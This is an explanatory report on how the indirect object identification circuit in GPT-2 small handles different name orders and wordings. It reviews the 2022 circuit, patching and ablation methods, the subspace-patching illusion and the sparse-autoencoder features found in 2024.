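# How the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small changes with name order, wording and names

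## The task, the model and the circuit published in 2022

Indirect object identification (IOI) is a sentence-completion task for language models. The prompt contains two names, one of which appears again as the subject of a later clause, and the correct next word is the other name. For "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct word is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang and colleagues, 2022) made the task well known among researchers by describing which parts of the language model GPT-2 small produce the answer. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does by the computations of its internal parts. Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier end-to-end explanation of a natural language-model behaviour on that scale.

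Their explanation is a circuit, a subset of the model's components and of the connections between them that supposedly carries out the task. They found and tested it using averages over many prompts with different wordings and names, and with the names in two orders. These averages can't show whether GPT-2 small handles all of those prompts with one mechanism.

### GPT-2 small and its attention heads

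OpenAI released GPT-2 in several sizes in 2019. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would fit next. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Hugging Face lists the default GPT-2 configuration as 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in total, and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Each layer also has an MLP, which transforms the information at each token separately.

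For every token in the prompt, the model keeps a vector of 768 numbers. The vector starts as a representation of the token and its position, and each head and each MLP adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, but whatever a layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. Because the vector has many dimensions, components can write in different directions without interfering with one another.

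An attention head moves information from the stream of one token to the stream of another. Its output at token $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at token $j$, the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ are fixed after training, and the attention weights $A_{ij}$ add up to one over token $i$ and the tokens before it. When $A_{ij}$ is large, the usual phrase is that the head "attends" from $i$ to $j$. The weights come from matching a query vector, computed at $i$, against a key vector computed at each $j$. What the head then copies is the value vector at $j$. Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of where to attend is separable from what gets copied, and the IOI circuit depends on that separation. An early head can influence a later one through its queries, its keys or its values, and only changes to the queries or keys alter where the later head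 attends.

Heads have two-part names, with layers and heads both numbered from zero, so head 9.9 is the tenth head of the tenth layer.

### The prompts

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from fifteen templates with slots for names, a place and an object. Either order of the two names fits every template. With A for the indirect object and B for the subject, the two orders are ABBA and BABA:

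| | ABBA | BABA |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | After John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to |
| IO (indirect object's name) | Mary, the first name | Mary, the second name |
| S1 (subject's name, first time) | John, the second name | John, the first name |
| Token after S1 | went | and |
| S2 (subject's name, second time) | John, after the comma | John, after the comma |
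| END (last token) | to | to |

The right answer is the same in both columns. The columns differ in where S1 and IO appear and, as a result, in which word follows S1.

The names came from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Each is a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary, so prompts from the same template line up token for token. Fifteen templates, two name orders and 9,900 ordered pairs of different names give 297,000 prompts, before counting the choices of place and object.

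The wording of the fifteen templates varies only modestly. Some are a single sentence ("While ... were commuting to the station, ...") and others are two. In most of them somebody gives an object, or decides or wants to give it. In two, the pair have a long argument and one afterwards "said to" the other. In all fifteen, the names first appear side by side, joined by "and", and the prompt stops at "to".

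### The circuit on one sentence

The circuit contains only attention heads. The MLPs stay in place and their role is unexplained, though knocking out the first MLP alone reverses which of the two names the model scores higher.

Sources differ on the number of heads in the circuit. The first version of *Interpretability in the Wild* reports 26 in seven classes, and a tutorial for TransformerLens, a software library for this kind of research, gives the same number. The abstracts of the NeurIPS workshop and ICLR conference versions give 28 but don't name the additional two. This report uses 26, which matches the number of heads listed individually in the first version.

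| Class | Heads | Writes at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | token after S1 | S1 |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | token after S1 |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | IO, S1 or S2, depending on the head |

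In the ABBA sentence "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the Previous Token Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend from "went" to the token before it and record at "went" that this token was "John". Nothing in the sentence has repeated yet, and the circuit uses this information later, when "John" appears again.

Two classes of heads detect the repetition at the second "John" (S2). Duplicate Token Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from S2 to S1, the first "John". Head 0.10 does too, though its attention spreads over the tokens in between. Induction Heads generally recognise a pattern of the form [A] [B] ... [A] and raise the score of [B] as the next token. Here, heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from S2 to "went", the token after S1, because the Previous Token Heads have copied information about "John" there. Heads 5.8 and 5.9 show a weaker form of the same attention pattern. An ordinary induction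 head would then promote "went" as the next word, but in the IOI circuit later heads use the output as a signal that "John" is repeated. Wang and colleagues did not work out how this second use functions inside the heads.

The earlier heads write this information to the residual stream of the second "John" (S2), but the model makes its prediction at "to" (END). The S-Inhibition Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 copy the information from S2 to END, attending to S2 with an average weight of 0.51. Their output enters the queries of the Name Mover Heads and makes them attend less to S1. It contains information about the subject's name and position, and the position information has the stronger effect. Knocking out all four S-Inhibition Heads nearly eliminates the circuit's preference for the right name.

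The Name Mover Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 then attend from the "to" position to the remaining name, here "Mary", and copy it into the prediction. The more one of these heads attends to a name, the more it raises that name's logit.

Negative Name Mover Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to the indirect object but lower its logit. With 11.10 already out of the circuit, knocking out 10.7 as well raises the score from 3.13 to 4.07, on the measure explained below. The researchers found the Backup Name Mover Heads by accident. They knocked out all three Name Movers and expected the behaviour to collapse, but the score fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. The backup class consists of the eight heads with the largest direct effect after that knockout, excluding heads already in another class. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like Name Movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9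 attend equally to both names and copy both, 11.2 prefers S1, and 9.7 attends to S2 and lowers its logit.

Wang and colleagues summarise the whole as an algorithm of three steps:

1. Identify all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

As a rule of English, the three steps are only a shortcut, and they give no answer when the prompt repeats the indirect object's name too. They also don't specify name order or wording, so they are the same for ABBA and BABA, and two quite different mechanisms could both count as implementing them.

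### How the researchers measured it

*Interpretability in the Wild* measures performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the IO name minus the logit of the S name. A positive value means that the model gives the right name a higher probability than the other name. GPT-2 small averages 3.56 over the whole prompt set; on a prompt with that value, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John". The IO name has the higher logit in 99.3% of prompts, and its average probability is 0.49. The paper studies the choice between two names, which is easier than predicting the right name outright, since a model can rank "Mary" above "John" and some third word above both. The task is still used as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses IOI because GPT-2 small gets some prompts right and others wrong, reports 79.7% accuracy, but it uses its own scoring,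 so this does not contradict the 99.3%.

To find the circuit the researchers relied on path patching, a refinement of ordinary patching. Patching replaces one internal activation with its value from another prompt and looks at what happens to the output. If a head's output changes, though, every later head that depends on it changes as well, and the measured effect mixes all those routes together. Path patching isolates one route, from a sending head to a chosen receiver, which may be the final logits or the queries, keys or values of particular later heads. It goes as follows:

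1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt, and store all activations from both runs.
2. Run the original prompt again with every head frozen at its original output, except the sender, which gets its output from the second prompt. Record what would now reach the receiver.
3. Run the original prompt a last time, insert the recorded value at the receiver, and let everything after it recompute.

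Freezing the heads in the second step blocks every route through a third head, so the effect can travel only directly or through MLPs. The fall in logit difference measures how much this one connection matters. The researchers averaged it over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

The second prompt comes from a reference set in which three unrelated names fill the three slots, as in "After Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". The grammar and length are unchanged, but no name repeats, so there is no indirect object to identify. The search worked backwards from the logits. The heads that affected the logits directly were the Name Movers and their negative counterparts. Path patching into the Name Movers' queries led to the S-Inhibition Heads, patching into the S-Inhibition Heads' values led to the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads, and patching into the Induction Heads' keys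 led to heads 2.2 and 4.11.

To test whether the important heads suffice, the researchers used mean ablation, which they also call knocking out. They replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over the reference set, so that the head no longer passed on anything about the particular names. The choice of reference set matters a great deal. In an earlier version of the work, they averaged over IOI prompts, and knocking out the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads did almost nothing, because the averages still contained the information that a name was repeated, though not which one.

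The researchers took each average within one template, so that the ablated heads would still supply what is common to prompts with that wording. This keeps the rest of the model from receiving nonsensical inputs, but it also means that a head outside the circuit can still contribute to a particular template through its average without being counted as part of the mechanism. The averages don't preserve information about name order, because the third name in the reference prompts matches neither of the first two, so those prompts can't be classed as ABBA or BABA.

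Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit against three criteria. $F(M)$ is the average logit difference of the full model, and $F(C)$ is the average logit difference when everything outside the circuit is knocked out.

A circuit is *faithful* if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. The difference was 0.46, so the circuit reaches 87% of the model's score. Because this compares two averages, overshooting on some prompts can cancel undershooting on others, and the circuit does not match the model well when the absolute errors on individual prompts are averaged instead. Faithfulness is also easy to achieve. A naive circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads, the negative heads or the three heads with diffuse attention, misses the model's score by only 0.1.

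*Completeness* is harder to meet. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, removing $K$ from the circuit and removing $K$ from the full model should have about the same result, so $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should stay small. If the model has a spare mechanism that the circuit lacks, removing some choice of $K$ will damage the circuit much more than the model. The circuit's 26 heads have too many subsets to check them all, so the researchers sampled. The gaps were small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads. Then the researchers built subsets greedily, at each step drawing ten candidate heads at random and removing the one that widened the gap most. This search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence). One such subset is 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2. These subsets mix heads from several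 classes, and the researchers could not say what the missing parts do. The circuit therefore fails the completeness test, and the naive circuit does about as badly in the greedy search.

*Minimality* means that no head is superfluous. For each head $v$, there should be some set $K$ of other heads such that removing $v$ after removing $K$ still changes the score noticeably. Every head met this criterion, but the threshold was low, and some heads contributed about 1% of the original logit difference.

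One of the discoverers later applied a stricter test, causal scrubbing, which checks individual paths between components, whereas mean ablation checks only heads. Causal scrubbing replaces the activations on every path outside the hypothesis with activations from a prompt that has the same template but different names. The circuit retained 50% of the logit difference with all MLP paths left open, and 22% with fewer paths open. In both cases, the spread across prompts was larger than the average. The tester suspected that different names activate different internal structures in the model, but did not test this directly. Together with the greedy search, these results suggest that the 26 heads include the components that matter most on average, but are unlikely to be the full mechanism on any given prompt.

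### What averaging leaves open

Nearly every number in the 2022 analysis is an average over templates, names and both name orders. Three different situations inside GPT-2 small could produce such averages.

The simplest possibility is that the same heads perform the same function on every prompt, so one explanation would cover the whole prompt set. Each S-Inhibition Head would pass on the same kind of signal for ABBA as for BABA and for every template, and the signal would vary only with the names.

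The same heads might instead take part in both name orders but carry different signals. Heads of one class could write different things into the residual stream depending on whether the subject's name comes first or second, and the later heads could respond correctly to both. A diagram of the circuit would look identical for the two orders. Measuring each head's importance separately for ABBA and BABA might not reveal the difference either, because the head's effect on the logits could be equally large in both. To find it, one would have to examine what the heads write, or move their outputs from prompts of one order into prompts of the other.

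Another possibility is that different prompts use different heads, which averaging can hide. A head that accounts for 30% of the logit difference in ABBA prompts and none of it in BABA prompts has the same 15% average as a head that matters equally in both. A head that accounts for 15% in only one of the fifteen templates averages 1%, which is below the 2% threshold the researchers used to select Backup Name Movers, so it would not appear in the circuit. These possibilities could also hold for different parts of the model, since the Name Movers might work the same way on every prompt while the heads that detect the repetition do not.

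Wang and colleagues thought it likely that the circuits for individual templates differ subtly and that they had found the one most active across the set. Their evidence was that the standard deviation of the logit difference is about 40% of its mean. They had no good hypothesis for this variation, but one guess was that components outside the circuit may bring in knowledge about what is being given. For example, "a dog" is a plausible recipient if Elizabeth decides to give a bone, whereas the recipient of a kiss is more likely to be a person. They did not test this guess because they had averaged every experiment over the full set of prompts.

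## What the circuit passes on about position and name, 2022–2023

An appendix to *Interpretability in the Wild* describes an experiment that contrasts the two name orders to study two kinds of information that the S-Inhibition Heads pass to the Name Mover Heads. The *token signal* is the identity of the repeated name, and it makes the Name Movers attend less to that name wherever it appears. The *position signal* is information about where the subject's name first appears (S1), and it makes them attend less to that position whatever name is there. In an ordinary prompt, both signals reduce attention to the same word, so the output alone can't show how much each contributes.

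### Six sets of prompts

To separate the signals, the researchers ran GPT-2 small on an altered version of each prompt and inserted the outputs of the four S-Inhibition Heads into the run on the original prompt. They used ordinary patching rather than path patching and recomputed everything after these heads, because the name-copying heads in the last layers affect one another.

They altered the prompts in three ways: replacing the names with random ones, swapping the first two names, and making the indirect object the subject of the second clause. Combining these changes gives six sets of prompts. The table shows an example from each set, based on the original prompt "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The logit differences are averages over the whole prompt set and always compare the IO and S names of the original prompt.

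| Prompt that supplies the S-Inhibition outputs | Position signal | Token signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After Mary and John ..., John gave | original | original | 3.55 |
| After Alice and Tom ..., Tom gave | original | random | 2.45 |
| After John and Mary ..., Mary gave | original | inverted | 1.77 |
| After John and Mary ..., John gave | inverted | original | -0.99 |
| After Tom and Alice ..., Tom gave | inverted | random | -1.96 |
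| After Mary and John ..., Mary gave | inverted | inverted | -3.16 |

The fall from 3.55 to -0.99 shows the effect of name order most directly, because the two prompts have the same wording, subject and right answer and differ only in which name comes first. Swapping IO and S1 turns an ABBA prompt into a BABA prompt and the reverse. When the S-Inhibition Heads supply a prompt with the signal for the opposite order, the model gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one, at odds of about 2.7 to 1. In all three prompt sets with an inverted position signal, the name order is the opposite of the original's and the score is negative. When the order matches, the score stays positive even if the token signal is for the wrong person.

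This rules out the simplest possibility that averaging left open, which is that the heads pass on a signal that varies only with the names. GPT-2 small could still use a single procedure for both ABBA and BABA. If that procedure records where the repeated name first appeared, its output would differ between the two orders, much as it differs between "John" and "Tom".

The experiment doesn't show how similar the two orders are in other respects. The researchers replaced the outputs of all four heads together, so the results don't show whether each head carries the position signal in both orders. They also averaged the results of patching from ABBA into BABA and from BABA into ABBA, which would hide any difference between the two directions.

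### A sum of two effects

Wang and colleagues found that a simple formula nearly reproduces the six results:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{pos} + 0.99\, S_{tok}$$

Here $S_{pos}$ is 1 for the original position signal and -1 for the inverted one. $S_{tok}$ is 1 for the original token signal, 0 for a random name and -1 for the inverted signal.

| $S_{pos}$ | $S_{tok}$ | Formula | Measured | Measured minus formula |
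|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.31 + 0.99 = 3.30 | 3.55 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.31 | 2.45 | 0.14 |
| 1 | -1 | 2.31 - 0.99 = 1.32 | 1.77 | 0.45 |
| -1 | 1 | -2.31 + 0.99 = -1.32 | -0.99 | 0.33 |
| -1 | 0 | -2.31 | -1.96 | 0.35 |
| -1 | -1 | -2.31 - 0.99 = -3.30 | -3.16 | 0.14 |

The mean error is 0.28, about 8% of the baseline score (the paper gives 7%). Every error has the same sign because the formula has no constant term. Adding a constant of 0.28 would cut the mean error to 0.10, less than 3% of the baseline. The model therefore seems to keep a slight preference for the right name whichever signals the S-Inhibition Heads supply, perhaps because of other components.

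A sum fits well because the two effects hardly interact. Inverting the position signal lowers the score by 4.4 to 4.9, whatever the token signal is. Inverting the token signal lowers it by 1.8 when the position signal is original and by 2.2 when it is inverted. The position signal therefore matters a little more than twice as much as the token signal. When both signals are inverted, the Name Movers attend to S1 and copy the subject's name almost as strongly as they normally copy the indirect object's. Together the two signals account for the full average difference between the Name Movers' attention to IO and to S1.

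### Where the position signal comes from

The S-Inhibition Heads attend to S2 and not to S1, so earlier heads must already have written S1's position at S2. The Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads are the likely candidates, because where they attend depends on S1's position.

Wang and colleagues tested this by patching the outputs of these two classes of heads. Patching in outputs from prompts with an altered position signal lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads. Outputs from prompts with a different repeated name in the same place had less than 8% of that effect. These early heads thus pass on where the repeated name first appeared and very little about which name it is. The researchers call this communication by pointer because the heads pass on the location of information instead of copying it.

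The token signal must take another route. The S-Inhibition Heads could probably read the name directly at S2, but the patching experiment doesn't test this.

The researchers also did not confirm from the weights that Duplicate Token Heads copy positional information. They only hypothesized that the three heads with diffuse attention (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9), which act on the keys of the S-Inhibition Heads, amplify the position signal.

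### Absolute position, distance or rank

The signal might give S1's position as a token number counted from the start of the prompt, or as the distance from S2 back to S1. Or it might only indicate whether the subject's name was the first or second of the two names.

One test in *Interpretability in the Wild* rules out absolute token position as the position signal from the S-Inhibition heads. The researchers took these heads' outputs from prompts with a longer opening, which moves every name further from the start but keeps S1 and S2 the same distance apart, and patched them into the original prompts. An absolute position would have pointed to the wrong token there, but the logit difference was 3.56 before patching and 3.57 after.

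Wang and colleagues expected most of the signal to be about the relative position of S1 and S2, partly because other researchers had seen induction heads do similar pointer arithmetic, but this remained a guess. Lengthening the opening preserves both the distance between S1 and S2 and the order of the names, while swapping the names changes both, so neither test can distinguish a signal about distance from one about order. In "After Mary and John went to the store, John", swapping the first two names increases the distance from six tokens to eight.

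Differently worded prompts could help, because the relation between distance and rank changes with the template. In the ABBA prompt "Then, Mary and John were thinking about going to the store. John", S1 is nine tokens before S2, which is farther than in the BABA version of the shorter sentence. Moving S-Inhibition outputs between such templates would show which interpretation is closer to the truth, but in the six-set experiment the two prompts always had the same wording. Work from 2024 with sparse features describes the position in a third way, as before or after the word "and".

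### The search for a single direction

If the position signal only has to distinguish two cases, a single direction in the model's activation space might be enough to carry it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) looked for such a direction in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and found that the usual way of testing a candidate can go wrong.

They used a finer version of patching, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction $v$ of length one. If $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the activations on prompts A and B, patching from A into B gives

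$$a_B^{\text{patched}} = a_B + (v^\top a_A - v^\top a_B)\, v$$

The patched activation has prompt A's value along $v$ and keeps prompt B's values in every perpendicular direction. In the IOI experiments, A and B differed only in name order, so a successful patch should make the model prefer the subject's name.

The search covered the stretch between the S-Inhibition Heads in layers 7 and 8 and the Name Movers in layers 9 and 10, always at the last token. Makelov and colleagues obtained three candidates:

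- The gradient direction is the direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that most strongly shifts the Name Movers' attention between the two names.
- The residual-stream direction lies in the same place, but it came from distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find the direction whose patching best makes the model behave as if the names were in the other order.
- The MLP direction came from the same search, run on the 3,072 hidden activations inside the MLP of layer 8. The 2022 analysis had found no significant role for this MLP.

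### How subspace patching can mislead

All three candidates, including the one in the MLP, affected the model's choice. Makelov and colleagues argue that the MLP result is an illusion and use a toy network to explain how it arises.

A patch along $v$ has an effect if the activations differ along $v$ between the two prompts and changing the activation along $v$ can change the output. But $v$ can meet both conditions by combining two directions that each meet only one. One is a *disconnected* direction, which varies between prompts but doesn't influence the output. The other is a *dormant* direction, which could influence the output but has the same value on all prompts, so the model doesn't use it to tell them apart.

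The toy network takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals $x$. The first hidden value is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant because it is always 0, and the third carries $x$ to the output. An input of 3 gives hidden values $(3, 0, 3)$, and an input of 5 gives $(5, 0, 5)$. Patching from the second run into the first along the mixed direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives $(4, 1, 3)$, and the output is $2 \times 1 + 3 = 5$. The patch changes the output from 3 to 5 by creating a new pathway through the dormant value, while the third value, which normally carries the information, stays at 3.

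An MLP in GPT-2 small has many directions that could form such mixtures. It maps 3,072 hidden activations to an output of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space don't affect its output. Some of the difference between ABBA and BABA prompts lies in those dimensions. Other directions in the hidden space would produce the position signal if something activated them. A search that optimizes only for the final effect can combine the two kinds of direction, and Makelov and colleagues expect this to be possible in most MLPs that sit between a head that writes a signal and a head that reads it.

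Researchers can detect the illusion by removing the disconnected part of a direction and patching again. The table gives the average fall in logit difference, as a percentage of its value before patching. At 100% the two names have equal scores, and above 100% the wrong name scores higher. The last column gives the share of patches after which the subject's name was the model's top prediction.

| What is patched | Fall in logit difference | Subject's name predicted |
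|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All hidden activations of the MLP | -8% | 0.0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Gradient direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the disconnected part is removed. Patching the entire MLP slightly increases the model's confidence in the right name, even though this patch includes all the MLP's information about name order.

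One objection is that the MLP might contain two real position signals that cancel each other out. Patching the whole MLP would then show no effect, while patching one direction would reveal a real signal. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't strictly rule this out, but they think it unlikely. They repeated the search on an MLP with random weights, adding the change that the patch made in its output to the real MLP's output, and found a direction with an even stronger effect. An MLP with random weights can't have learned anything about names, so finding such a direction is not evidence that the real MLP contains a position signal.

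### What survives the test

The residual-stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect when its disconnected part is removed. Later components read every dimension of the residual stream, so the researchers counted as disconnected whatever the Name Movers' queries can't read. Only a small part of the direction is disconnected in this sense. The direction is also close to the gradient direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions in a space of this size. Of the components that write along it, only the S-Inhibition Heads had outputs that differed between ABBA and BABA.

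This result agrees with the 2022 one, which used a different method. Wang and colleagues' fall from 3.55 to -0.99 is 128% on the table's scale, close to the 123.6% for the whole residual stream, though the prompts differed. The newer experiment also shows that one direction in the 768-dimensional residual stream is enough to reverse the model's preference. That direction may not hold everything about order, since a search over 100 dimensions reached 190%, but such a search also has far more freedom to push the model beyond what real prompts produce.

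### Describing activations by names and order

A direction that reverses the model's choice need not describe everything a head computes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, attempted a fuller description. They approximated each activation in the circuit as an average plus three vectors:

$$a \approx \bar{a} + u_{IO} + u_{S} + u_{order}$$

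Each indirect object's name has its own vector $u_{IO}$, each subject's name has its own $u_S$, and each name order has its own $u_{order}$. To get the vector for ABBA, for example, the researchers averaged the activations over all ABBA prompts and subtracted the overall average $\bar{a}$. They did this for the queries, keys, values and outputs of all 26 heads, using 20,000 prompts.

If the description is right, replacing the ABBA vector with the BABA vector should have the same effect as inserting the activation from the real BABA prompt. Makelov and colleagues made such edits to whole groups of heads, and the edited model made the same prediction as the model with the real activation more than 80% of the time. This agreement is weak evidence for edits to the subject's name, because those predictions mostly agreed even without an edit.

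The choice of attributes mattered, but one alternative description produced nearly the same approximations. It gave each name a different vector depending on whether the name came first or second, which would fit better if GPT-2 small represented "Mary" differently in the two places. For the most part, it added a similar order vector to every name. Order and name therefore contribute separately inside the heads, which fits the 2022 formula, where the two effects add up.

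A sum of three vectors, one each for the first, second and third name in the sentence, fitted the heads' activations poorly. The activations depend on whether the third name matches the first or the second, and this sum has no term for that.

The circuit diagram puts the three Name Movers in one class, but they depend on name and order in different proportions. The researchers found this by working out how much each pair of query and key vectors contributes to attention. In heads 9.6 and 9.9, the subject's name in the query lowers attention to the subject, and order contributes as well. In head 10.0, the query contains both the subject's name and the indirect object's name. Each lowers attention to the person it names, so the head effectively relies on order alone to choose between them. The indirect object's name reaches this query from 9.6 and 9.9, which copy it to the last token one layer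 earlier.

Makelov and colleagues compared their vectors with features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained without labels to reconstruct activations from a few active units. Autoencoders trained on the queries of head 10.0 often split name order into ten or more features, each active on a small group of prompts with no evident common meaning. This splitting is weak evidence that the head has many different position signals. The researchers found the same splitting in a toy model with only two underlying cases, because the training objective can favour many features over two.

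### Order varied, wording did not

The experiments consistently indicate that the S-Inhibition Heads as a group work for both ABBA and BABA prompts, that their output differs between the two orders, and that the Name Movers need the output that matches the prompt's order. There is much less evidence about wording, and the six-set experiment has no separate figures for individual templates.

Both Makelov papers used only three templates, so that the names would line up token for token. All three open with "Then," followed by the two names joined by "and". The researchers trained on two templates, about an argument and about having fun somewhere, and tested on the third, in which the pair are working and one decides to give the other something. They also changed the names, objects and places. The residual-stream direction worked on this unseen wording, which is some evidence that the position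 signal isn't specific to one sentence. The researchers say their results also hold with a more varied set of templates, similar to the 2022 set, but they give no breakdown.

In the successful test, each patch used two prompts with the same wording, so it measured the gap between ABBA and BABA within a template. The test could therefore succeed even if the signal had quite different values in different templates, as long as the gap stayed about the same.

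## Opposite signals for the two name orders, found with sparse features in 2024

Experiments up to 2023 showed that the S-Inhibition Heads pass on different position signals for ABBA and BABA prompts, but not what those signals describe. In May and June 2024, two research groups studied this with sparse autoencoders, and both concluded that GPT-2 small represents whether the repeated name first appeared before or after the "and" that joins the two names. The second group also found that this information reduces a Name Mover Head's attention to the second name in ABBA prompts but increases it in BABA prompts.

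### Splitting an activation into features

From an activation $a$, a sparse autoencoder computes a list of strengths $f$, and then it rebuilds $a$ by adding up fixed directions weighted by those strengths:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc}), \qquad a = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i + \varepsilon$$

Each direction $d_i$ is a feature, and $f_i$ is its strength on the current token. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a strength is never negative. The vector $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error, the part the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Training penalises both the error and the sum of the strengths, and the second penalty leaves most features inactive on any one token. After training, researchers work out what a feature responds to, mostly by reading the passages where it is strongest.

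Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one autoencoder for each attention layer of GPT-2 small. Each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers before the matrix $W_O$ maps them into the residual stream. The researchers joined these into a single vector of 768 numbers, so a feature belongs to the whole layer and can capture a signal that several heads write together. To see which heads write a feature, they cut its direction into 12 slices, one per head, and compared their lengths. Head $k$'s share of feature $i$ is

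$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

Working with features helps here because most heads have several unrelated roles. Kissane and colleagues estimated that this is true of at least 90% of the 144 heads, after inspecting the ten features with the largest share for each head. Head 10.2, a Backup Name Mover in the IOI circuit, also copies digits and completes web addresses.

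### From a feature to a later head's attention

A head's attention from token $i$ to token $j$ depends on a score, which softmax turns into an attention weight. Apart from constant scaling, the score is

$$\text{score}_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the residual streams at the two tokens. If both streams are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each token. A pair contributes

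$$f_p\, g_q \left(d_p^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, e_q\right)$$

where $d_p$ and $f_p$ are the direction and strength of a feature at token $i$, and $e_q$ and $g_q$ are those of a feature at token $j$. The part in brackets never changes after training. If it is -0.5 and the strengths are 2 and 3, the pair lowers the score by 3. Since strengths can't be negative, a given pair either always raises the score or always lowers it.

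In the IOI circuit, the position signal reaches the Name Movers through an S-Inhibition Head. Replacing $d_p$ with $W_O W_V d_p$, using that head's matrices, gives the feature's form after the head has copied it from S2 to END. This calculation assumes that the head attends to S2, and it ignores every other route, including those through the MLPs.

### Two sentences with different features

The first comparison of the two orders by feature came from Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. They analysed one sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the version with the first two names swapped. They trained autoencoders with 24,576 features each on the output of every attention layer. For the MLPs they used transcoders, which resemble autoencoders but predict a layer's output from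 its input. With the attention weights held fixed, the effect of each active feature on the next becomes a simple multiplication, and the researchers could trace an answer backwards:

1. Run the model once with transcoders in place of the MLPs, and record which features are active.
2. Work backwards from the logit of the answer. Each feature's attribution score is its strength multiplied by the rate at which the logit changes with that strength.
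3. Drop any feature whose attribution score falls below a threshold as soon as the trace reaches it, so that earlier features get no credit for effects that pass through it.
4. For the heads that matter in what remains, split the attention score into feature pairs, and trace those features back in the same way.

Ge and colleagues call this hierarchical attribution. On 20 IOI prompts and at 30 thresholds, it recovered more of the logit than the usual method, which drops weak features only after completing the trace. Hierarchical attribution doesn't knock out any part of the model, so backup heads can't distort the result, but it also doesn't show what the model would do without a given feature.

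The heads largely agree with the 2022 circuit. Ge and colleagues name ten pivotal heads, and seven of them appear in that circuit in the same roles: 2.2, 5.5, 6.9, 7.3, 8.10, 9.6 and 9.9. Heads 3.2, 4.1 and 7.6 are new, and the list contains no Duplicate Token Heads. The features on which these heads operate differ between the two sentences at four places:

| Token | "When John and Mary ..." (BABA) | "When Mary and John ..." (ABBA) |
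|---|---|---|
| IO ("Mary") | *Consecutive Entity*: a name or object that comes after "and" | *Centered Entity*: the first mention of a seemingly important name or object |
| Token after S1 | "and" itself | "went", with features for an earlier pair joined by "and" |
| S2 ("John") | "and" came after the earlier "John" | a pair joined by "and" came before the word that followed the earlier "John" |
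| END ("to") | directs attention to the *Consecutive Entity* | directs attention to the *Centered Entity* |

The two columns are asymmetric because GPT-2 processes text from left to right. When "Mary" comes after "and", the model can mark her as the second member of a pair. When "Mary" comes first, the features at that token can't depend on the later "and", so the model can use only the more general *Centered Entity* features. Ge and colleagues point out that another prominent name earlier in the text would also activate these features and could become a second candidate for the answer.

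They overstate the difference when they describe the two circuits as made of "completely different SAE features". They also report that the features for the words "John", "and" and "Mary" play the same role in both sentences, as do those marking "John" as the previous token and those marking words after which a name or object is likely. The circuits differ in how the model records the pair of names and which name it then selects. The researchers call their interpretation non-rigorous and caution that it might not hold for other inputs. This is a serious limitation because they used only one sentence in each order.

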